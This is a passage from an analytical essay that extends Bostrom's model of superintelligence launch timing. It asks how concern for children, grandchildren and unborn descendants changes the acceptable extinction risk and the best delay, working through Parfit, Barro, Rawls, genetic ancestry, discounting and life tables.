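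Promises can be broken, however, and a developer who holds back while the other secretly races leaves their child at −5. This is the most serious practical objection to the revision, which requires parents to stake their children's lives on what other people will do. Parfit's condition about *k* is a partial answer, since nobody has to hold back alone. But parents can be more or less confident that others will cooperate. In the two-person race, holding back gives your child a better prospect than an all-out race only if the other developer is more than 60% likely to hold back too.

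It matters even more whether your choice affects the other developer's. If they are certain to race unless you hold back, 60% is also the point at which holding back becomes best for your own child, so you can choose it without adopting a new morality. If they won't react to anything you do, racing is better for your child by 3 however much you trust them. Inspections that let each developer see what the other is doing can therefore achieve what trust alone cannot, provided each would respond to what they saw.

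Adams doubts that Parfit has found a fault in common-sense morality. He thinks it is "implausibly romantic" to judge a moral theory by what would happen if everybody followed it perfectly, because nobody expects that of any theory. He thinks it would be fairer to ask what happens when a society teaches a morality and people follow it as imperfectly as they usually do. He also suggests that many people's moral aims are things to do, not outcomes to bring about. For example, a doctor may think she should do her best for the patient in front of her, even if this leaves her no money for equipment that would help more patients later.

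A father could say the same about his daughter, but less convincingly. If he raced for her sake and she ended up at −2, it would be little comfort to her that he had done his duty. What happens to the children is surely most of the reason for having duties to them, since, as Parfit points out, morality isn't a set of pointless rules meant to test our obedience.

Adams makes a better point in reporting Arthur Kuflik's argument that common-sense morality already contains the revision. Under common-sense morality, the fishermen should get together and limit their catch, and it is unfair for any of them to go on fishing freely while the others hold back. Parfit later accepted this. If Kuflik is right, a developer who says "I'm only doing it for my kids" cannot appeal to common-sense morality for support, at least where enough other developers are willing to slow down.

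Adams also points out that Parfit's argument applies only when everyone's children would do better if all the parents held back. He suspects that in most real conflicts some families would win and others would lose. A small change to the example produces such a conflict. Suppose one developer is well ahead, so that racing gains her child 12 instead of 8. If both race, her child is at +2 and the other developer's is at −2. As a parent, she has no reason to prefer that both hold back, which would leave her child at 0. Common-sense morality is then no longer self-defeating in Parfit's sense, and his revision does not require her to slow down.

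His argument also does little for anyone outside the race. A schoolteacher's son loses 10 when both developers race, and gains nothing from either family's wealth. His mother faces no dilemma, because she has no development of her own to hold back. The ordinary duty not to endanger other people's children protects her son, and both developers owe him that duty whichever of them is ahead.

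## Grandchildren and descendants not yet born

The developers' children and the schoolteacher's son are already alive, so a failed launch would take something from them. But many of the descendants people hope for do not exist yet. A woman of thirty may want children, her mother may want grandchildren, and her grandfather may like to think that people with his surname will still be around in 2300. How much concern for relatives belongs in a reckoning of extinction risk depends partly on whether those relatives exist yet.

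Grandchildren who are already alive raise few new difficulties. A grandfather can love a five-year-old granddaughter for her own sake, as her parents do, and she has as much to lose as any other child. Most theories of well-being treat her much as they treat a son or daughter. On Parfit's success theory, however, a grandfather usually has less at stake in how she turns out, because he isn't the one bringing her up.

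Bostrom thinks that concern for living relatives may make little difference to the best launch date. A grandparent might prefer to wait for a grandchild's sake, while the grandchild might prefer to hurry because an eighty-year-old can't wait long. He suggests that these preferences might "total up to roughly a wash". That could be true of a whole society but not of a particular family. A widow with six grandchildren and no living elders has nobody to hurry for except herself. The balance also depends on both generations being alive. Concern for people not yet born has no counterpart in the other direction, because no launch date can help relatives who have already died.

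### Hoping for a grandchild

Suppose Ruth is sixty, her only daughter is thirty, and both want the daughter to have a child. Then a launch fails and everyone dies. The grandson who would have been born two years later does not lose his life, because he never exists. On a person-affecting view, the years he would have lived don't count toward the total.

But Ruth exists, and a person-affecting view counts her interests. If she has an interest in having a grandchild, the failed launch harms her by preventing it. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, made a similar point in reply to Bostrom. He objected mainly to Bostrom's narrow account of welfare, and less to the person-affecting view itself. That account left out existing people's wishes for their children to have happy lives and for the world not to end.

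Whether Ruth's disappointed hope is a loss to her depends on the theory of well-being. According to hedonism, a sudden extinction deprives her only of the pleasure she would have had from a grandson.

The unrestricted desire theory counts all of Ruth's wish for a grandchild, so it is bad for her that there won't be one, even if she would have died before the birth. The theory treats her father's wish for people with his surname in 2300 the same way, along with anyone's wish that humanity should never die out. Readers who doubted that a stranger's recovery could benefit Parfit will probably doubt this too.

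A success theorist needs to know exactly what Ruth wants. A desire to be the grandmother who collects a boy from school is about her own life, but a desire for the family to carry on for centuries mostly isn't. The latter might be about one's own life for someone who has spent forty years building up a farm to hand on. Ruth's daughter wants to bring up a child, which is plainly a desire about her own life, so the same unborn boy can matter more to the daughter's well-being than to Ruth's. Overvold would count Ruth's wish to hold her grandson, which requires her to exist, but not her wish that he do well after she dies.

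Parfit's sample objective list includes having children, so the daughter misses something good. For Ruth's loss to count, the list would need a separate entry for having grandchildren, or this would have to come under close relationships. Either way, Ruth loses the chance of a good rather than one she already has.

Frankfurt's account of love doesn't cover Ruth's feelings for an unborn grandson, because he holds that nobody can substitute for a loved one, and Ruth would be just as pleased with a granddaughter. She can already love her daughter, who wants the child too. Perhaps she can also love the family as a whole, since Frankfurt allows that people can love traditions.

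The hope of having children is not always a reason for caution. Medicine that restored people's youth would presumably restore their fertility, so a successful launch might give a childless couple in their fifties their only chance of a child. Ruth's daughter can have a child without a launch, so for her the same hope is a reason to avoid the risk.

### A chain of parents

Economists have a standard way of extending a parent's concern to people whom the parent will never meet. In 1974 Robert Barro proposed a model in which parents care about their own consumption and about their children's well-being. Bernheim and Bagwell (1986), in *Is Everything Neutral?*, give his formula, in which each generation's well-being depends on what it consumes and on the well-being of the next generation. The simplest version adds the two parts together:

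*U*₀ = *v*₀ + *βU*₁

Here *U*₀ is the parent's well-being as the model measures it, *v*₀ is how good the parent's life is apart from any concern for others, and *β* is the weight the parent gives to the child's well-being, *U*₁. But *U*₁ already includes the child's concern for the grandchild, and so on down the line. Writing this out gives

*U*₀ = *v*₀ + *βv*₁ + *β*²*v*₂ + *β*³*v*₃ + *β*⁴*v*₄ + …

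With *β* = 0.5, children count for 50% as much as a parent's own life, grandchildren 25%, great-grandchildren 12.5% and the fourth generation about 6%. A mother doesn't need to think about the fourth generation for this to work, because she cares about her son, he will care about his daughter, and each later parent does the same. Since ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1, an endless line of descendants with lives as good as hers counts for as much as her own life.

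Barro and Gary Becker later used the same idea to explain how many children people have. In their version, a parent with *n* children gives each of them a weight *a*(*n*), which falls as the number of children rises:

*U*₀ = *v*₀ + *a*(*n*) × *n* × *U*₁

If the weight of each child did not fall as the number of children rose, the sum could grow without limit. Suppose everyone had two children and gave each a weight of a half. The two children would together count for as much as the parent, as would the four grandchildren at a quarter each, and every later generation would add the same amount again. If each child's weight is instead 0.5 divided by the square root of the number of children, or about 0.35 for each of two, the sixteen members of the fourth generation together count for 25% as much as the parent, or less than 2% each.

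In these models, later descendants matter to a person only through their effect on the generations in between. The models imply that if Ruth's daughter were happy without children, Ruth would lose nothing by having no grandchildren. But many women want grandchildren for themselves, and this wish can conflict with what their children want.

Adding the chain to Bostrom's calculation can leave the acceptable risk almost unchanged. Suppose a woman with no children yet uses *β* = 0.5, counts only years of life, and expects each of her descendants to live 80 years without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it. If nobody ever launches, her total is 40 years of her own plus 80 for her descendants. A successful launch gives 1,400 years of her own plus 1,400 for her descendants. Her acceptable risk is therefore 1 − 120/2,800, or about 96%, compared with 97% for herself alone. The difference is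 small because her descendants, who would never live if the launch failed, would live much longer if it succeeded.

One commenter under Bostrom's post thought caring about "your kids or kids kids" would change the result dramatically, because people could still realise the value later. This is right if refusing to launch now leaves open the option of launching later. Suppose someone will find a safe way to build superintelligence in time for the woman's grandchildren, so that they and all later generations will live 1,400 years anyway. Refusing now is then worth 40 years for her, 40 for her children and 700 for later generations, and her acceptable risk falls to 72%. If *β* is 0.9 instead of 0.5, it falls to 18%. So for someone who cares about many generations of descendants, it matters a great deal whether the alternative to launching now is launching later or never.

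### Heads of families

John Rawls also extended self-interest down the family line, for a different purpose. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he asks what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their place in it. He assumes they take no interest in one another's interests. They know they all belong to the same generation, but not which one.

The choosers in Rawls's original position cannot change whether earlier generations saved. If they care only about themselves, they have no reason to save for later generations either. Rawls therefore treats them as heads of families who want at least their nearer descendants to do well. They remain indifferent to one another, but each now looks after a family's interests.

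Jane English and Susan Moller Okin both objected that Rawls's choosers provide for posterity only because he has already given them a wish to, so his argument assumes the concern it should justify. In a 1977 article, English argued that Rawls did not need this assumption, because the choosers could pick the rule for saving that they would want earlier generations to have followed. Even someone with no interest in children would then have a reason to pick a generous rule. Rawls adopted a similar solution in his later work. English and Okin also objected that having heads of families speak for everyone at home hides the question of whether families treat their own members justly.

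The charge of circularity applies to the gamble too. Anyone who argues that a self-interested person would refuse a 50% risk for the sake of their descendants has already counted those descendants among that person's interests. That assumption may be accurate for most parents, but it gives an egoist who doesn't care what happens after his death no reason to refuse. English's solution won't persuade him either, because it works only for people who don't know which generation they belong to, and he knows he belongs to this one.

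### Whose descendants they are

People who care about remote descendants often think of them as their own flesh and blood. A child inherits half of a parent's DNA, a grandchild about a quarter, and a great-great-grandchild about 6%, which happens to match the economists' chain with *β* = 0.5. The halving soon leaves almost nothing. *Genes and queens* calculates that if William the Conqueror lived 33 generations ago, someone alive today could expect to have inherited from him less than one base pair, the smallest unit of DNA, out of 3.2 billion.

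Since DNA passes down in pieces, many descendants inherit none of it from a given ancestor. *Counting the genetic ancestors from source populations in members of an admixed population* describes a simple model of this. A parent passes on 22 pieces, one for each chromosome other than the sex chromosomes. Each further generation cuts the inherited DNA into about 33 more pieces, but twice as many ancestors now share them. The average number of pieces that a descendant *k* generations away gets from one ancestor is therefore

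*λ* = (22 + 33(*k* − 1))/2^(*k* − 1),

and the chance of getting at least one is 1 − e^(−*λ*). A great-great-grandchild is practically certain to have some of Ruth's DNA. A descendant ten generations away has about a 46% chance, and one fifteen generations away has about a 3% chance.

Descendants could be one's own for reasons other than genes, as parents of adopted children know. Perhaps descent itself is enough, however little DNA comes with it. But lines of descent soon merge. *Tracing very long-term kinship networks using SOCSIM* points out that counting two parents, four grandparents and so on gives each of us about 10 billion ancestors a thousand years ago. Far fewer people were alive then, so the same individuals must fill many places in the family tree.

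The statistician Joseph Chang proved in 1999 that if people choose partners at random, the number of generations back to the most recent ancestor everyone shares is close to the base-two logarithm of the population. For a million people, that is 20 generations, or about 500 years.

Real people tend to marry neighbours and people who speak their language. Rohde, Olson and Chang allowed for this in *Modelling the recent common ancestry of all living humans* (2004), using two models of populations divided into social and geographical groups, and still found a recent common ancestor. In *Research on Ancestry*, Steve Olson explains that occasional marriages between groups are enough to connect the whole population. He writes that the most recent common ancestor of everyone now alive probably lived in the first millennium BC, but possibly in the first millennium AD. A few thousand years before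 that, everybody was an ancestor of either all the people living today or none of them.

The same should happen in the other direction. *When did humankind's last common ancestor live?* calculates that, if the population stays at eight billion and people choose partners at random, at least one person alive now will be an ancestor of the whole species in about a thousand years. With realistic marriages it would take longer. Eventually, though, Ruth will be an ancestor of everyone or of no one. If her line lasts, her descendants and humanity will be the same people, so she can't favour one over the other. Her reason for caring about them may still be partial, but in practice she will want what an impartial person wants for that generation.

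Families start to merge within a few generations. Each of Ruth's great-great-grandchildren will have fifteen other great-great-grandparents, most of whom she has never met. If she cares about those children, she also has a reason to care whether the strangers' families survive.

Bernheim and Bagwell used this merging to object to Barro's model. If every couple has two children, a person shares descendants with two others of their own generation within two generations, ten within three and 42 within four. These links join up, so in a population of 25 million couples with random marriage, the next three generations would connect all but about 1,100 couples in a single network.

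This has absurd consequences if parents adjust their gifts as the model predicts. Suppose Ruth and her son-in-law's father both give money to the same grandchild, and the government takes £1,000 from Ruth and gives it to him. She gives £1,000 less, he gives £1,000 more, and everyone ends up where they started. Once such links join nearly everybody, no tax or benefit can redistribute anything, and even prices stop mattering. Bernheim and Bagwell conclude that the world is not even approximately like the model.

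This is strong evidence that families do not manage their money as a single endless dynasty, but weaker evidence about how much they care about their descendants. Someone can badly want great-grandchildren without changing their will every time the government changes a tax, and no inheritance can make up for extinction.

### Whether people care about the unborn

Commenters on Bostrom's paper argued in 2026 about how much people care about descendants who don't exist yet. One objected that considerations for existing people are not the same as a person-affecting view, because existing people care about the future of humanity. Another replied that nearly everyone cares mainly about themselves, their living families and their friends.

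The second commenter pointed to falling birth rates, how heavily people discount the future in their own finances, and political debates that are almost always about people alive now. Even with climate change, a possible exception, emissions have kept rising because people want cheap fuel. The commenter also cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which people did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked the plainest version of the question.

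The critic answered that governments plan climate policy decades ahead and nuclear waste storage hundreds of years ahead. They concentrate on the near future, the critic argued, because the distant future is hard to predict, not because they don't care about it. Bostrom replied that governments spend much less on such efforts than on the current population, and may even leave future generations worse off by running up debts. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, similarly justifies faster AI development by its benefits to the billions of people now alive. He says hardly anyone asks him about the next billion years except in debates about AI.

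Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. A couple who stop at one child may care intensely about whether that child has children. Rising emissions don't show that people are indifferent to the future, since Parfit's fishermen would overfish even if they loved their families. And someone can think extinction terrible without thinking it uniquely bad. But birth rates do count against the strongest version of the economists' chain. If descendants were simply a way of carrying on one's own life, people who spend more on living longer should also want more children. Yet as countries get richer, people spend more on living longer and have fewer children.

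The critic's best example was a world in which everyone becomes infertile but otherwise lives happily until they die. The critic predicted that practically any politician would call this a catastrophe. Nobody in the example dies early or loses a living child, so it isolates people's stake in the unborn. The prediction seems safe, but it covers only what politicians would say, not what they would give up to prevent such an outcome.

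The two sides disagreed less than it seemed. The critic accepted that people care less about future generations than about people alive now. The other commenter accepted that most people have some concern for humanity's future, but thought this concern would have to be very strong to outweigh their interest in whether they develop Alzheimer's or whether their parents die.

Concern for descendants need not be that strong to affect the timing of a launch. Another commenter modified Bostrom's model by supposing that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. They would then delay the launch past the selfish optimum until the extra delay had reduced their life expectancy by 10%. In Bostrom's undiscounted model, someone with 40 years left could wait a little over four years within that limit even if the delay did nothing to make the launch safer,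 and longer if it did.

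## How counting children changes the acceptable risk

A four-year wait takes up much more of a 75-year-old's expected remaining life than a five-year-old's, so how much concern for relatives should change a parent's decision depends on the relatives' ages as well as on how much the parent cares about them. Bostrom calculates for an average member of the world's population, so the family calculations below are not his. They apply his formulas to invented households and, later, to American death rates.

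Each calculation uses a family weight, which is how much a year of a relative's life counts for the parent if a year of the parent's own life counts as 1. The arithmetic is the same whether the parent values a child's years as part of their own good or for the child's sake.

### Now or never

Suppose a parent can expect 35 more years without superintelligence, and their two young children can expect 75 more each. The choice is again between launching now and never launching, and a successful launch gives each of them 1,400 years. A parent who counted only their own years would accept a risk of up to 1 − 35/1,400 = 97.5%.

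Now give each child a family weight of *w*. Without a launch, the family's total is 35 + 150*w* years. After a successful launch, it is 1,400 + 2,800*w*. The gamble is worth taking if

*x* < 1 − (35 + 150*w*)/(1,400 + 2,800*w*).

At a weight of 1, the acceptable risk is 1 − 185/4,200, or 95.6%. Having two children whom the parent values as much as their own life lowers the acceptable risk by less than two percentage points.

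Counting children makes more difference to the acceptable risk when the gain from a successful launch is smaller. If a launch added only 20 years to each life, the acceptable risk would fall from 36% for the parent alone to 24% for the family. Discounting distant years has a similar effect because it reduces the value of the gain. At Bostrom's medium rate of 3% a year, counting children lowers the acceptable risk from 48% to 35%.

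| Weight of each child | Success gives 1,400 years | Success adds 20 years | 1,400 years, discounted at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (parent only) | 97.5% | 36% | 48% |
| 0.5 | 96.1% | 27% | 38% |
| 1 | 95.6% | 24% | 35% |
| 2 | 95.2% | 23% | 33% |
| Children only | 94.6% | 21% | 29% |

Caring more about the children barely changes the acceptable risk in the first column, because the family's acceptable risk is always a weighted average of the risks that its members should accept for themselves. A parent who cared only about the children would still accept a 94.6% risk, since on these assumptions the gamble is good for the children. Each child here stands to gain more than 1,300 years, whereas the daughter of the mother who refused the doctor's treatment could only lose by it.

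As with more distant descendants, the acceptable risk changes if refusing to launch now allows a safer launch later. Suppose someone would launch safely in 40 years, too late for the parent but in time for the children. The children would live roughly 1,400 years whether the successful launch came now or then, so a dangerous launch now would risk a great deal for them and add little. The parent alone would still accept a risk of 97.5%. With both children counted at a weight of 1, the acceptable risk falls to about 33%, and at a weight of 2 it falls to about 20%.

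### Choosing a date

Bostrom's timing model lets people wait. It assumes that the risk of a failed launch falls by a constant percentage each year as safety research advances. The best time to launch, in years from now, is then

*t*\* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)].

Here *p*₀ is the risk of extinction if the launch happened today, and *r* is the rate at which that risk falls. (If the risk falls by 10% a year, *r* is −ln 0.9, or about 0.105.) As before, *m*₀ is the mortality hazard without superintelligence, and *m*₁, the hazard after a successful launch, is 1/1,400.

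The formula comes from comparing what a person gains and loses by waiting slightly longer. Suppose the risk has fallen to *p*. Another year of waiting reduces it by about *r* × *p*. But the person has a chance *m*₀ of dying during that year, and so of missing a launch that would have succeeded with probability 1 − *p*. Against that loss, the year of waiting is itself a year of life, which is worth 1/1,400 of the prize. Waiting stops being worthwhile when the two sides balance:

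*r* × *p* = *m*₀ × (1 − *p*) − *m*₁.

Solving this for *p* gives the risk at which the person should want to launch:

*p*\* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*).

The logarithm in Bostrom's formula gives the time the risk takes to fall from *p*₀ to *p*\*. If the risk is already below *p*\*, the best time is now. For Bostrom's average person, with 40 years left, *p*\* is 18.6%. If the initial risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year, that person should wait about eight months, according to Bostrom's table.

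A parent with 35 years left has a hazard of 1/35, which makes *p*\* about 20.8%. An initial risk of 20% is already below that, so the parent should want to launch at once. A child with 75 years left has a hazard of 1/75, which makes *p*\* about 10.6%. The risk takes six years to fall that far.

The best launch date for the whole family maximizes the weighted total of their expected years. With two children, each given a weight of 1, that date is about 3.3 years from now, when the risk has fallen to about 14%. Compared with an immediate launch, the parent loses about 22 of 1,120 expected years and each child gains about 33. The best delay is 2.2 years if each child has a weight of a half, and 4.3 years if each has a weight of 2. No weight makes the best delay longer than the six years that would be best for the children alone.

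Counting children affects the launch date more than the original choice of whether to launch at all. A parent who left them out of the calculation would launch at a 20% risk, even though waiting a few years could reduce that risk by nearly a third.

### Love up and down the generations

Bostrom thinks concern for living relatives might come to "roughly a wash", because parents may love people other than their children. He finds it unclear whether friendship favours an earlier or a later launch. Very old people may have fewer people who care about them because many of their friends have died, but very young people have not had time to make many friends. He also considers the prioritarian view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. If old people count as worse off because they have less life left, their interests, including their interest in their grandchildren,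 get extra weight. Bostrom thinks this might favour a slightly later launch, but he calls the effect subtle.

For society as a whole, the effects of caring about one's children and caring about one's parents cancel exactly if love is equally strong in both directions. Suppose a father gives his daughter's years a weight of *d*, she gives his a weight of *u*, and each gives their own a weight of 1. If we add up what they both care about, the father's years count 1 + *u* times and the daughter's count 1 + *d* times. When *u* and *d* are equal, both sets of years grow by the same factor, so the best date is the same as if neither cared about the other, whatever their ages.

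Parents and children may well not care about each other equally, since, as Aristotle observed, parents start loving first. A five-year-old depends on her mother but doesn't worry about her mother dying. If parents give children a weight of 1 and children give parents a weight of a half, the best delay for one parent and one child with the life expectancies above rises only from 2.2 years to 2.6. So Bostrom's "roughly a wash" holds up quite well as a claim about society, even if care is rather unequal.

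The argument that family concerns cancel out is much less convincing when one person is making the decision. A mother deciding about a launch weighs it by how much she cares about each member of her family, and her daughter's love for her doesn't enter the calculation. Only concern for her own parents, if they are still alive, can offset her concern for her children.

Suppose the family of three also has a grandmother with 12 years left. Her hazard in Bostrom's model is 1/12, so each year of waiting gives her an 8% chance of missing the launch, more than six times the child's chance. If the parent gives her a weight of a quarter, the family's best delay falls from 3.3 years to about 1.4. Above a weight of about 0.47, the best delay is zero, even though both children still count fully.

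A childless man looking after his father is in the opposite position to the widow with six grandchildren, so an average of the two would not represent either of them.

Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that the "wash" argument covers only people who are alive today, while he also cares about future generations. Like Kulveit, he thinks Bostrom leaves out too many of people's preferences. Haggstrom expects that if you asked an average person what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept in return for living to 1,000, they would swear at you instead of naming a percentage.

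His point about future generations changes the calculation. People who do not yet exist don't get older while a launch waits, so delay makes their prospects safer without taking anything from them, as long as nothing else wipes out humanity in the meantime. If the parent with 35 years left ignores living relatives but counts all future generations together as one more life of 1,400 years, the best delay rises from nothing to almost six years, about as long as the child would wait. That is a modest weight to give to everybody who might ever live, though the calculation can't settle whether to give it.

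### Death rates that rise with age

People do not die at a constant rate, though Bostrom's method assumes they do. If a parent has 35 years left, the method gives them a chance of about 2.9% of dying in the next year. *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) reports that a 45-year-old American can expect 36.5 more years but has only a 0.28% chance of dying before 46, because most of the danger comes decades later. For a five-year-old, who can expect another 74.5 years, the method gives a chance of about 1.3% of dying in the next year, while the actual chance is 0.015%.

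The same problem affects Bostrom's average person. A hazard of 2.5% would kill about 200 million of the world's eight billion people in a year. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million, or 0.8%. Putting 0.8% into his timing formula, with an initial risk of 20% falling by 10% a year, lengthens the best delay from eight months to about 11 years. (The right answer for people now alive is somewhat shorter, because their death rate will rise as they get older.)

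Using real death rates requires only a small change to the condition for launching. Replace the constant *m*₀ with *m*, the hazard at whatever age the person will have reached by then, and launch when

*r* × *p* = *m* × (1 − *p*) − 1/1,400.

With the death rates that Arias and colleagues report and the same 20% initial risk, the 45-year-old parent no longer wants an immediate launch. The best launch date for the parent is about 12.5 years away, when the risk has fallen to about 5%. For the five-year-old child, it is about 30 years away, when the risk is below 1%. For the parent and two five-year-olds together, with the children given a weight of 1, it is about 18 years away.

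| Risk if launched today | Parent of 45 | Child of 5 | Parent and two children |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 years | 24 years | 12 years |
| 20% | 12.5 years | 30 years | 18 years |
| 50% | 17 years | 35 years | 23 years |

The correction moves the parent's own best date by over 12 years, more than the five or six that counting the children adds. It also sharpens the conflict within the family. If the launch waited until the child's best date, about a quarter of the 45-year-olds would be dead by then. The parent's expected remaining life would be about 1,050 years, compared with nearly 1,270 for a launch at the parent's own best date.

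The best delay also depends on sex. The Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table* gives separate death rates for American men and women in 2023. With those rates, the best delay is 11 years for a man of 45 and nearly 14 for a woman of the same age. It is about 26 years for a five-year-old boy and about 33 for a five-year-old girl, because young men die more often than young women.

The difference between the two methods is especially clear when safety research is slow. If the risk started at 20% and fell by only 1% a year, a child with a constant hazard of 1/75 should want to launch at once. With real death rates, the same child should wait about 37 years. The constant hazard overstates the risk of dying in childhood, and therefore the benefit of launching early.

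These numbers rest on a period life table, the kind that Arias and colleagues compile, which shows what would happen to people who lived their whole lives under one year's death rates. It doesn't account for future medical progress, which would make waiting safer and so lengthen the best delays. Bostrom's 1,400 years, which he describes as conservative, also fits children poorly. A ten-year-old American currently has about a 0.01% chance of dying within a year, so an annual hazard of 1/1,400 would make her about seven times as likely to die in a given year after a successful launch. This has little effect on the results. If success removed every risk of death, the five-year-old's best delay would fall from 30 years to about 26.

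Real death rates also change the test of the "wash". A grandmother of 75 has 12.5 years left on average, but her chance of dying in the next year is 2.8%, not the 8% that a constant death rate would imply. If she counts as much as each of the children, the family's best delay falls from 18 years to about seven. She no longer cancels the delay completely, however much weight she gets, because the best date for her alone is still about a month away.

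Seven years is still much sooner than the 12.5 years that the parent would choose for themselves, so a parent who counts two children and their own mother equally should want an earlier launch than a parent who counts nobody else. The mother's effect exactly cancels the children's only if she gets a weight of about a quarter, which would be a coincidence.

Bostrom recognises in a footnote that the people who decide may not be typical. He imagines that they always come from a group that is neither very old nor very sick, and that benefits from waiting for decades. After those decades, a new group may have taken over, with its own reasons for delay. If the members of each group also have young children and no living parents, concern for their families will strengthen the tendency to delay.

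### When the child should hurry too

The launch dates so far assume that life after a launch is no better than life now, and that distant years count as much as near ones. Changing either assumption alone makes little difference to the child's best date. With the 20% initial risk, doubling the quality of life after a launch brings that date forward from 30 years to 28. Discounting at 3% a year, with no improvement in quality, pushes it back from 30 to 31.

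Together, they bring it forward to about six years.

| Assumptions | Parent of 45 | Child of 5 | Parent and two children |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting, life no better | 12.5 years | 30 years | 18 years |
| No discounting, life twice as good | 12 years | 28 years | 17.5 years |
| 3% discounting, life no better | 14 years | 31 years | 19.5 years |
| 3% discounting, life twice as good | 4 years | 6 years | 5 years |
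| 3% discounting, life ten times as good | At once | Within days | At once |

The combination has such a large effect because discounting lowers the value of whatever is delayed. Without discounting, a very long and wonderful life is worth as much if it begins in 2056 as if it begins today, provided the person is alive to enjoy it, as a five-year-old almost certainly will be. With discounting, each year of delay takes about 3% off the value of everything after the launch. The year spent waiting makes up for that loss if life afterwards is no better than life now, but not if it is far better. Bostrom notes the same reversal in his models, where discounting delays the launch if people gain only extra years but speeds it up if the gain in quality is large enough.

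Even an unlimited improvement in quality has a limited effect. As life after a launch gets better and better, the highest risk at which an immediate launch is best approaches

(*m* + *ρ*)/(*m* + *ρ* + *r*),

where *ρ* is the discount rate. For the child, this is about 22%. An initial risk of 20% is just below it, so immediate launch can be best. If the initial risk were 50%, the child should still wait nearly eight years, however wonderful the world on the other side. And without discounting, no improvement in quality would bring the child's date any closer than about 26 years at the 20% initial risk.

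How much better life could get depends on how good it is already. Bostrom points out that people with a poor quality of life can rationally accept more risk. Life might become ten times as good for a child in constant pain, but that is harder to imagine for a healthy girl with friends and a garden.

A more ordinary reason to hurry is that waiting may be dangerous for children too. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that something else kills everyone, such as an engineered pandemic, and that a successful launch would remove this danger. With no discounting and no gain in quality, the child's best delay falls from 30 years to about 8.5, and the parent's falls from 12.5 to between five and six. Children can wait longer mainly because they are so unlikely to die young, and a danger that threatened every age equally would remove much of that advantage.

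### Discounting a child's future

At a discount rate of 3% a year, a year of life 30 years from now counts for about 40% as much as a year of life today. A parent who applies this rate to a five-year-old values a year of the child's life at 35 less than half as much as a year of it now.

Perhaps people may discount their own futures this way. Someone who would rather have a good holiday this summer than a slightly better one in ten years harms nobody else by taking it. But a parent who discounts their child's future is applying their own impatience to somebody else's life. The year when the child is 35 will matter to the child as much as this year matters to the parent. If the parent counts the child's years for the child's own sake, it is hard to see why the parent's impatience should make those years count for less.

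The child's own impatience is no better a guide, because five-year-olds discount the future very steeply and parents often overrule them for that reason.

The parent could have better reasons for counting distant years less, such as doubting that a successful launch would provide 1,400 years or that its benefits would last. But those doubts belong in the probabilities, and Bostrom deliberately keeps the risk of dying out of his discount rate. A real 3% yearly chance of losing everything would mean about a 60% chance of losing it within 30 years. Anyone who believes the danger is that high should say so, and should ask whether a launch would raise or lower that risk.

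A parent could also discount a child's later years because they care specifically about their own part in the child's life. On Parfit's success theory, a mother might reasonably count the years she spends bringing up her daughter and give little weight to the daughter's life at 300. She would be judging which of her daughter's years count towards her own good, which wouldn't justify giving the later years little weight for the daughter's sake.

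The choice of discount rate can matter more than the family weights. Suppose that life would be twice as good after a successful launch for the 45-year-old parent and the two five-year-olds. The best delay is about five years if the parent discounts everyone's years at 3%, but about 27 years if the parent discounts only their own. The delay is longer in the second case because the children's undiscounted centuries make up most of the total, even though each child still has a weight of only 1 for a year of life today.

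Some parents will find it odd to let a child's life at age 900 influence the decision at all. They want their child to grow up, find people to love and reach a decent age, but may have no particular hopes for the 1,300 years after that. This preference differs from discounting because it gives full weight to the child's life at 60 and much less to anything beyond a normal lifespan.

Bostrom discusses an extreme version of this attitude, the "full cup" view, on which it is bad to die before about 70 but living much longer does not make a person significantly better off. Suppose that the choice is between launching now and never launching, that only years before the age of 70 count, and that life gets no better after a launch. With the death rates in Arias and colleagues' table, a five-year-old can expect to live almost 62 of the 65 years before 70 without a launch. A successful launch would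 add fewer than two, so the acceptable risk for the child is about 2.5%, compared with 94.6% when every year counts. For the parent of 45 it is about 6%. The grandmother of 75 has nothing to lose either way, because none of her remaining years count.

Bostrom rejects the full cup view. He suspects that extra years after 70 seem less valuable because people now associate them with illness, loneliness and loss. He sees no reason why life should stop being worth having at 70 if medicine restored everyone's youth and friends and family could expect to live on too. He also cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most a month of a remaining year for excellent health.

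That is a good argument against treating the years after 70 as worthless. A parent can accept it and still think that losing the first 70 years would be worse for a child than missing the next 1,300. Those first 70 years can include a childhood, a career and a family, which are many of the things parents hope for, and a five-year-old has had hardly any of them. How much more weight the early years deserve depends on what makes a life good, but a parent who gives them even somewhat more should accept a much lower risk than 95%.

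## What having children does to decisions about risk

The family weights in those calculations (a half, 1 and 2) were illustrations. Economists have measured something close to a family weight by comparing how much people will pay to make themselves a little safer with how much they will pay to do the same for a child.

### What people pay for a child's safety

Suppose someone would pay $900 to reduce their own risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Ten thousand such people would together pay $9 million and could expect to prevent one death, so economists put the value of a statistical life at $9 million. If the same person would pay $1,800 for an equal reduction in a child's risk, they value preventing the child's death twice as highly as preventing their own.

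*Valuing Children's Fatality Risk Reductions* (Robinson, Raich and Hammitt, 2019) reviews studies that estimated the value of reducing fatality risk for both children and adults. The value for children ranged from 0.6 to 2.9 times the value for adults, and most estimates were above 1.5 times.

These ratios compare deaths, but a family weight compares years of life. A five-year-old American can expect to live about 74.5 more years and a 45-year-old about 36.5, so a child who dies loses roughly twice as many years. Multiplying a ratio by 36.5/74.5 gives the weight of one year of the child's life. The table does this for the studies in an earlier draft by Robinson and colleagues, whose ratios differ slightly from the published ones.

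| Whose choices | Danger | Ratio per death | Weight per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents in Milan | Respiratory illness, cancer, road accidents | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Parents in Hattiesburg, Mississippi | Skin cancer | 1.6 or 2.9 | 0.8 or 1.4 |
| American adults | Foodborne illness, road accidents | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| French adults | Foodborne illness | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| American buyers of bicycle helmets | Cycling accidents | 0.7 | 0.3 |
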